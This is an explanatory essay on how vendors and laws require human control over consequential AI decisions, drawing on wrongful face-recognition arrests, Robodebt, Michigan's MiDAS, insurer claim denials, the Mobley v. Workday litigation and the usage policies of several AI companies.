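# Human control over consequential uses of AI, and how vendors can get customers to keep it

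## What the requirement says and where it came from

Human control over consequential uses of AI is the requirement that a person, not software alone, makes decisions that materially affect someone's rights, safety, health, money, work, home, education or access to essential services. Examples include arrests, loan refusals and benefit cuts. Most large companies that sell AI now ask their customers to keep a person in control of such decisions, and several laws also require it. This is difficult for the seller to ensure because the customer makes the decisions.

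A case from Kentucky shows how the roles divide. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash an allegedly fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, and security cameras recorded his face. Ryan Kilmer, a police detective, ran a still from the footage through a face recognition system, which linked it to a mugshot and a Facebook profile. Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal newspaper, reports in *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* that Kilmer concluded the suspect was Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the mugshot. In the criminal complaint he wrote that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the faces matched. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he made bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check.

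Osorio brought a wrongful-arrest suit against Kilmer over a face recognition match. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge had to take Osorio's allegations as true at this stage, and later evidence could contradict them.

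Four parties appear here, and they recur in almost every dispute over human control:

- The vendor is the company that develops or sells the system. EU law calls it the provider.
- The customer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, in this case the Florence Police Department. EU law calls it the deployer.
- The reviewer is the person at the customer who examines the output before or after it takes effect. That was Kilmer.
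- The affected person is the one about whom the customer decides, here Osorio.

The Florence department's policy already treated a face match as only a lead, and officers had to investigate further to establish probable cause (the grounds for suspicion that US law requires for an arrest). The technical reason for such a rule is that a face recognition search returns the stored photographs most like an unknown face, even when none of them shows the right person. In that case every candidate is wrong, as another wrongly arrested man argues in the lawsuit that WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) covers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested after bad matches since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). That count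 is a minimum because it includes only known cases, and it doesn't provide an error rate.

If a police department cannot be sure that its own detective follows its policy, a vendor can be even less sure. Microsoft ran into this problem when it first wrote the requirement.

### Microsoft's call for regulation

In June 2018, during the controversy over the separation of migrant families at the US border, social media users found an old marketing post in which Microsoft described a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Some people called on Microsoft to cancel the contract. Microsoft replied that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, not facial recognition. But the dispute had raised a wider question about what vendors owe the public when governments buy their products, which Microsoft addressed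 on 13 July in *Facial recognition technology*, a long post asking for government regulation.

Microsoft first raised human control as a question for legislators. It asked whether police use of facial recognition should be subject to human oversight, including limits on using "unaided facial recognition technology as evidence of an individual's guilt or innocence". It also warned that companies might decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or purchases without human involvement. It suggested that Congress appoint a bipartisan expert commission to work out the answers, and did not yet propose a rule of its own.

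Microsoft gave two reasons for wanting a law instead of leaving vendors to attach conditions to their own sales. The first was that in a democracy, elected governments should regulate companies, rather than companies regulating governments. The second was that if only one or two vendors changed their practices, customers could keep buying from the rest. This second reason applies with some force to human review, because review takes up the customer's staff time, which gives less demanding rivals an advantage over a vendor that insists on it.

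Microsoft also admitted that its control over customers varied with the product. It could control the use of a complete service, or the work of its own consultants, fairly tightly, but it had far less control over a third party that built a face recognition system from Microsoft's general infrastructure and off-the-shelf components.

### "Encourage and help"

On 6 December 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Facial Recognition* (2018). Microsoft published its own *Facial recognition* the same day, adopting six principles for its work and aiming to have them in operation by the end of March 2019. The human control requirement comes from the third principle, on accountability. The verbs used in the principles differ a good deal from one to the next.

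| Principle | What Microsoft promised | On whom the duty falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | To work towards technology that treats all people fairly | Microsoft |
| Transparency | To document and explain what the technology can and cannot do | Microsoft |
| Accountability | To "encourage and help" customers to keep "an appropriate level of human control" over uses with consequential effects on people | Microsoft, but only to encourage and help |
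| Non-discrimination | To prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service | The customer, by contract |
| Notice and consent | To encourage private-sector customers to notify people and obtain their consent | Microsoft, but only to encourage |
| Lawful surveillance | To argue for legal safeguards, and to refuse deployments that it believes would endanger democratic freedoms | Microsoft |

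A vendor that promises to "encourage" customers commits to persuading them. A promise to "help" them is more tangible, and Microsoft did promise training resources and other materials. A vendor can keep both promises while its customers ignore the advice. The customer still decides whether to have a reviewer, whom to appoint, which uses count as consequential, and what level of control is appropriate. A police department that made arrests straight from a list of matches would not have broken the accountability principle, because the principle placed no duty on the department.

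Microsoft was stricter about discrimination, which it chose to prohibit in its terms of service, so a customer that discriminated unlawfully would also be in breach of contract. The company did not explain why it used softer wording for human control. One likely reason is that discrimination was already illegal, so the contract only repeated a duty customers already had. For human control, Microsoft would have had to define the duty itself and find a way to check compliance.

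The help came largely as documentation. In March 2019, as part of putting the principles into practice, Microsoft issued a Transparency Note for Face API, its face recognition service for developers. In it, Microsoft told customers to think of the system as including the people who operate it, the people subject to it and the surroundings in which it runs, as well as the software. In its integration guidance Microsoft advised customers to "keep a human in the loop" and reminded them that they were responsible for complying with the law. In 2022 Microsoft announced more specific guidance, on using human review to find and resolve misidentifications, in its post *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The post also announced a Limited Access policy, a step towards selecting customers rather than only advising them.

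### The law Microsoft proposed

What the company would not impose by contract in 2018 it asked legislators to impose by statute. In the December post Microsoft proposed that any organisation deploying facial recognition should have to carry out "meaningful human review" of the results before making a final decision in "consequential use cases". The reviewers were to be qualified people. The law would define the cases, and Microsoft named three kinds of consequence that should bring a decision within them:

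- a risk of bodily or emotional harm to a consumer
- possible effects on human or fundamental rights
- interference with a consumer's personal freedom or privacy

This duty would have fallen on the customer. Vendors would have had to publish documentation that ordinary customers and consumers could understand, and to open their services to independent testing for accuracy and bias. Microsoft conceded that people also make errors and have biases, but it argued for human review partly because an organisation that relies on a face match remains answerable under discrimination law for what it then decides.

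Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, responded the next day. It welcomed the demand for meaningful review but objected to limiting it to consequential cases. It wrote that the three headings were fairly broad but might still set too high a threshold. It gave the example of a woman who wrongly loses a job because of facial recognition. The group could not tell from Microsoft's wording whether the employer had violated her fundamental rights or impinged on her personal freedom.

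Microsoft's own examples support the objection. In July it had raised concerns about jobs and credit. Its December post described people who are denied government services, admission to an event or the chance to buy something because of a false match. A person turned away from a concert doesn't fit comfortably under any of the three headings, unless the upset counts as emotional harm. In Microsoft's defence, the wording allowed a broad reading, since a decision need only "create a risk" of harm, and Microsoft left the final definition to legislators. Still, a customer trying to work out whether its hiring software needed a reviewer would have had little guidance.

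Public Knowledge also noticed that Microsoft proposed no court-order requirement for identifying someone once, from a single image, as Kilmer did in the Florence case. Microsoft wanted police to obtain a court order only before using the technology for ongoing surveillance of a particular person in public, with an exception for emergencies. The review requirement might have filled this gap, because an arrest restricts personal freedom. But Microsoft had written that requirement in terms of "consumers", and it is not obvious that a criminal suspect is one.

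### From faces to language models and agents

The requirement soon extended beyond facial recognition. A Microsoft witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the company reviewed "sensitive uses" of all its AI systems, with triggers much like the 2018 list: effects on a person's legal standing or opportunities, psychological or physical harm, and human rights. The requirement then expanded to cover text written by language models, such as draft police reports, and later the actions that agents, systems that act on their own, may take without asking.

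### The basic terms

A *human in the loop* must approve each output before it takes effect. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, work this way with Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report. An officer has to check the draft, and a supervisor then approves it, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a bank's software might freeze suspicious accounts immediately while an analyst monitors the freezes and can lift any of them.

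Both terms describe where the person stands in the process, not whether the person does any good there. In one Gilbert case, the officer had signed a statement that they had reviewed the AI-drafted report in detail. ABC15 reported that a court commissioner still gave the evidence limited weight because he had so little information about how much the AI had contributed.

*Meaningful review* is the stronger notion, and means review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. A detective who receives a face match, finds out where the man was on the day of the crime and is free to drop him as a suspect has carried out a meaningful review. Kilmer was in the loop, but by Osorio's account he did no such review. Diario Judicial describes the pictures in the court file as showing two Black men with facial hair who differ in head shape, haircut, features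 and complexion.

Extra checks may not make a review meaningful if they depend on the output they are meant to test. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, followed an 85 percent match with a photo lineup and arrested Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail. He lived 400 miles away, and his time cards recorded him at work when the crime took place. In a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, quoted by Reason, the ACLU explains the flaw in such lineups. The software picks a candidate because he resembles the culprit, while police choose the other faces because they resemble the candidate. A witness will therefore tend to pick the candidate even when he is innocent. The ACLU is arguing for its client, but its reasoning does not depend on the facts of his case.

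*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In September 2023 a casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, flagged a visitor, Jason Killinger, as a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. The responding officer, Richard Jager, arrested him anyway and suspected that he had an accomplice at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The licence should have counted against the match, but Jager treated it as a sign of conspiracy. He testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none. One officer's bias may not fully explain the arrest, because Jager had telephoned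 his sergeant about the conflicting documents and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger.

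## How automated outputs lead to decisions that no one answers for

Each party to the Reno arrest could say someone else was responsible. Officer Jager could point to the casino's alert and his sergeant's instruction. The sergeant had only a phone call to go on, and the casino had supplied a match but not made the arrest. An *accountability gap* opens when an automated output drives a decision that no person or organisation can properly answer for. It usually arises unplanned from ordinary choices by the customer, the vendor and the reviewer, and the affected person is often the last to discover it.

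### How the gap opens

Suppose an employer receives 3,000 applications for one post and buys software that scores each against the job description. Recruiters start at the top of the list and stop once they have enough people to interview. Nobody reads the application in position 2,000, so its score has settled the outcome without anyone deciding against it. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins before any final decision, when merit becomes a score. The EU's Court of Justice took a related view of credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

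The vendor describes the same score as advice. Workday, whose personnel software many large employers use, said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that its recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. That may well be an accurate description of the contract and the settings, but it leaves open what recruiters do with the scores. The employer, meanwhile, can say that it relied on a specialist product whose workings it cannot inspect.

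Adding a human reviewer may change little. A recruiter who sees a score of 34 out of 100 may not know which facts lowered it. Agreeing takes one click, but to disagree she has to read the whole application and perhaps defend her choice if the hire goes badly. If her manager expects 200 applications an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. Experiments on automation bias show that people miss machine errors even under easier conditions.

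The rejected applicant sees none of this. Derek Mobley, a finance graduate with experience in IT and customer service, sent more than 100 applications to employers that used Workday, and every one failed. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, which made him suspect a bot. The timing doesn't prove that, because a recruiter might have made the decision hours before the software sent the email. Few lawsuits have been filed over such tools, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many applicants don't know employers use them.

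### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) approaches the problem philosophically, starting from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have a suitable alternative. For ordinary machines, Matthias argued, responsibility depends on the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

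A machine that learns while it operates does not fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall office building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning method but could not have predicted what the lift would do that day, because it had since changed its own settings in response to the building. Even a proof that the system will eventually minimise waiting times does not rule out this wait. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

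He also rejected the obvious remedy of human review. His example was a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. One could require an expert to confirm each diagnosis, but if an expert were available for every machine, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He argued that supervision also fails when the machine has better information than the person or acts too fast for anyone to follow. His objection is still a problem for anyone who recommends human review, since customers often buy a system to save the staff time that a proper review would take. It has less force where the machine can sort the easy cases and leave an expert enough time for the hard ones.

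Matthias's argument works better for blame than for liability. He treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often makes an organisation pay for harm it could not have foreseen in detail, as when an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. Even when a system is unpredictable, someone chose to use it. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings. He set this aside as a separate point, but it is close to the main point for the vendor of a hiring tool. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap.

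### Elish's moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied what happens when somebody is blamed anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure in a system they had little control over, and this protects the technology instead of the person.

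Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators believed that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish objects that the public account concentrated on the operators and neglected the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

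She applied the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while supervising a system that seldom required her to intervene, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

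In an earlier abstract, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish connected the problem to the promise that a "human in the loop" lets human judgment trump automation. If that person has no practical power to overrule the system, they mainly serve as someone to blame. A vendor that requires its customers to appoint a reviewer, but doesn't ask whether the reviewer has enough time or information, could expose the reviewer to blame without making the person affected by the decision any safer.

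### Can the organisation answer instead?

A natural reply to both writers is that the organisation can answer for the outcome, whatever its operator could or couldn't do. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the general claim in *Responsibility Incorporated*, which opens with the 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. An official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Pettit argues that the company can bear full responsibility in such a case, because it faces significant choices, can judge the value of the options and can act on that judgment. He adds that individual members may have excuses that the company lacks. For instance, a junior officer may not have known what others were failing to do, while the company was in a position to find out.

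The law is mostly consistent with this view. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that institutions are legal persons, which can have duties and be liable, while no legal system treats an AI system as one. So the customer or the vendor could be held liable even where there is a philosophical gap in responsibility.

Holding someone liable afterwards is still a poor substitute for a correct decision. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that organisations should be liable, but argues that where a system can act, they must also put preventive controls in place beforehand and keep evidence that someone can later examine. Otherwise the affected person bears the loss until a court or an inquiry addresses it, which took years in most of the following cases.

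### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not machine learning. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Its software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and looked for discrepancies. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lawfully claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. Unless the recipient could produce evidence such as old payslips, the department could treat the difference as a debt.

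The department's secretary and ministers were formally in charge of the scheme, could see legal advice and complaints, and had the power to stop it. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that income averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. Compliance officers had earlier checked discrepancies with employers, but they lost much of that role. According to evidence at the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, one of these officers, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the secretary in 2017 to warn her about it. The scheme continued until late 2019.

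In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. He approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. In July 2023 the commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

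Senior people were eventually held responsible. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct, but it could not sanction those who had left. The compensation came from public money. The people with the most authority over the scheme also had the most information, so the failure cannot be explained by their not knowing how the machine worked. Matthias's theory doesn't fit this case well, because any official could have checked the averaging with a calculator.

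### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system built largely by the vendor Fast Enterprises. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee examining the case. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

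The agency's managers were in charge and had chosen to let the system decide many cases alone, so those cases had no reviewer whose knowledge or effort anyone could assess. When the agency checked 22,427 decisions the computer had made without staff, it found that 93 percent were wrong. Its later, wider review included cases in which staff had taken some part, and 44 percent of those were wrong too. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so comparing the two rates does not measure how much the staff helped, but decisions were often wrong even with some human involvement.

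The agency said in 2017 that it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. By then, some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt. Claimants had also sued contractors in a separate federal case, but the state paid the *Bauserman* settlement.

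### Robert Williams in Detroit

A detective was involved between the face recognition result and the decision to arrest Robert Williams. After a thief stole watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through a face recognition system. The system returned an old driver's licence photograph of Williams as a candidate. According to the ACLU, which represented him, it was only the ninth most likely match. The report sent to Detroit stated that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause.

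The detective put the licence photograph into a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had only watched the same video and had not been in the shop during the theft. A magistrate then signed the warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case.

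The detective could read the warning, and he could have asked Williams where he had been that evening. Williams later found a video he had posted while driving home from work at about the time of the theft. Elish's term fits the detective less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island, because he had the time and power to reach another result. More troubling, the contractor's identification and the magistrate's signature looked like independent checks, but both depended on the original match.

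Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the vendor, DataWorks Plus. In June 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that directly followed one. It also promised to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

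### Near-automatic denials by health insurers

At the US health insurers, doctors had formal authority over denials. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the procedure on a bill matched a diagnosis for which the company would pay. If it did not, a company doctor signed the denial. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former company doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

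Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. A patient could still receive the bill. A class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, alleges that the company used PxDx to avoid the medical review that its plans promised. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims and let others go forward, deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

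UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, alleges that the insurer used these estimates to override patients' doctors and end payment for nursing care too early. Lokken's family says it spent about $150,000 on his care after UnitedHealth stopped paying. The plaintiffs also allege that patients win about 90 percent of appeals against such denials but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. That would not mean 90 percent of all denials are wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps to plan care and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions.

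Official figures show that refusals rose, but they don't establish why. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Lokken* because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An insurer's description of its review process can therefore become a promise it has to answer for. The 2025 rulings in the two cases did not decide whether the insurers did what the patients allege.

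### When the vendor may be liable: *Mobley v. Workday*

Both insurers ran these systems within their own corporate groups, so the patients knew which company to sue. Derek Mobley had applied for jobs at many employers that used software from one vendor, Workday. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability.

Workday did not employ the recruiters who might have rejected Mobley, so his case relies on a theory of agency. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Mobley argues that if employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, Workday acted as their agent and can be liable in its own right. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because it did not adequately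 support this claim. She let Mobley amend it, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, then filed a brief supporting his theory, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes.

In July 2024 Lin let the amended case proceed. She did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", since nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but found it plausible that customers had delegated hiring functions to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

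In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. She held that common evidence could address whether the tools disadvantaged them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. She also thought it possible that a low score amounted to a recommendation to reject, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* in Mealey's. Workday later argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, relying partly on *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. HR Dive reported that Lin found *Loper Bright* did not apply.

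Lin's order of 22 June 2026 matters most for vendors. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected this argument. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out for an employer. Lin also let the California claims cover applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from California. But she struck out a new theory that Workday was liable because it used the same hiring procedures for its own staff.

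None of these rulings found that Workday was an agent or that its tools discriminated. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They argue that the products apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

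In its November briefs, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday relies heavily on the argument that people at its customers control hiring decisions. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters and hiring managers decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine delegation job by job. It adds that customers enable and configure the features, and that there is "no evidence" that the tools scored most of the people in the age collective. Applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison may weaken the claim that the tools caused particular rejections, but it can't by itself rule out discrimination, because rejection rates can differ between groups even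 when individual applicants report similar experiences.

The agency theory gives a vendor a financial reason to care whether its customers actually review its software's outputs. Workday has better evidence that employers kept the decision if recruiters regularly read low-scoring applications and advance some of them, while the plaintiffs have better evidence that employers delegated it if recruiters never look below a certain score. Under the older arrangement, in which Microsoft promised only to encourage and help, a customer's failure to review outputs properly had little financial effect on the vendor.

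This incentive has limits, and it may partly discourage real review. Good review by recruiters would not necessarily protect a vendor whose scores are biased, because Lin treated the effect of the tools as a common question regardless of how much weight employers gave them. A vendor also has reason to want proof that a person clicked "reject", which is much easier to produce than proof that the person considered the application. It might even avoid checking how recruiters use the scores, since records showing that they follow every score could help the plaintiffs. If courts accept a click as sufficient proof of human control, the recruiter takes the blame for the tool's errors and the vendor has little reason to ask for more than a click.

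## Deciding which uses need human control

An office that uses a language model may produce thousands of outputs a week, most of which matter little to anyone outside it. Having a person review them all would use up the time the customer bought the system to save. Vendors and legislators therefore have to choose which uses need a reviewer. Some choose by area, such as credit, housing or employment, while others choose by the effect on the person. The best-known effect test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way.

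### What each approach misses

A list of areas is simple to apply, because a bank knows when it is lending and a landlord knows when he is letting a flat, but any such list has gaps. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, doesn't include choosing tenants for a private landlord. It covers social housing as a public benefit, and it covers credit scoring, but a tool that ranked would-be tenants by their references could fall outside both. It also covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car or home insurance. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so these gaps will remain until the Commission amends it.

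A broad area can also include too many uses. Software that allocates desks falls under employment, but hardly anyone would want a person to review its decisions. The AI Act deals with this by naming specific uses within each area. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who examined the Act's treatment of workplace AI, makes the more basic objection that the Act regulates AI much like a potentially unsafe product, and so does little about employers' power over workers.

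An effect test can close the gaps, but it is harder to apply. Losing one shift may only inconvenience one worker and leave another unable to pay rent, and the employer seldom knows which. The customer also has to judge the effects of its own decisions, and judging them to be small saves it staff time. Public Knowledge raised a similar difficulty about Microsoft's 2018 proposal.

A use's effects can be a better guide than its area when a vendor has time to study each case. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for checking drivers at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons and verifying the identities of prisoners moving around inside. All three uses are in law enforcement, but Microsoft's internal reviewers treated them differently. They declined to support the traffic stops, because errors in uncontrolled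 settings could lead to wrongful arrests. They agreed to a trial inside the prisons, on condition that people kept appropriate control and the agency trained its staff. These decisions took an internal committee and discussions with the customer. A vendor cannot do that for every business that signs up for a model online, so it must rely mostly on written lists.

### The current lists

Most current lists name areas of use and add some test of a use's effect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has eleven "High-risk Areas". Three of them (legal, medical and finance) mainly concern advice to individuals, and the other eight concern decisions about individuals. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review. These include any step that could "materially affect" someone's important interests, such as their safety, rights or use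 of essential services. An earlier version referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also names transactions and submissions, which an agent might make without anyone thinking of them as decisions.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights unless a person supervises them. Microsoft requires its own staff to report a project for internal review if it falls into any of three sensitive-use categories. California's privacy regulations use the term "significant decision", which means a decision that results in the provision or denial of certain services or opportunities, according to the National Law Review's *The CCPA and Automated Decision-Making Technologies (ADMT)* (2025).

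| List | What brings a use within it | Areas | Do favourable decisions count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A recommendation in a listed area | Legal; medical; finance; credit; insurance; housing; employment; education and credentials; healthcare access; public benefits and services; legal status and adjudication | Yes, with four exceptions |
| OpenAI | A step that "materially affects" a person | Areas "such as" employment; education; housing; credit and finance; insurance; medical; legal; migration; government services; law enforcement, intelligence and national security; critical infrastructure; safety components of products | Yes, if the effect is material |
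| Google | An automated decision with a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights | For example employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance and social welfare | No |
| Microsoft | Denial of consequential services, risk of harm, or infringement of human rights | Services such as finance, housing, insurance, education, employment and healthcare | Not as a denial, but they may under the other two headings |
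| EU AI Act, Annex III | A listed use, unless the system has no material influence on decisions | Biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services; law enforcement; migration; justice and democratic processes | Yes |
| California | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a "significant decision" | Finance and lending; housing; education; employment and contracting; healthcare | Yes |

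The lists also differ in what they require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require their customers to have a person review or supervise a listed use. In the EU, Annex III systems will have to meet a set of requirements, including human oversight, from 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under the Commission's draft, a vendor cannot take a system off the list just by adding a human reviewer.

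California takes nearly the opposite approach. Its rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having an informed person with real authority make the decision. Otherwise, it must notify consumers, explain its use of the technology on request and usually let them opt out. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An employer that adds a competent reviewer to its hiring tool may therefore have no duties left under California's rules, although it would have met only one of several duties in the EU.

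Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone, even if a human reviews them, and this covers arrests like Osorio's. OpenAI requires both human review and its own prior approval for law enforcement uses.

### The boundaries in Anthropic's exclusions

Anthropic also lists related uses that do not need review, and these exclusions help to show where the hard boundaries lie.

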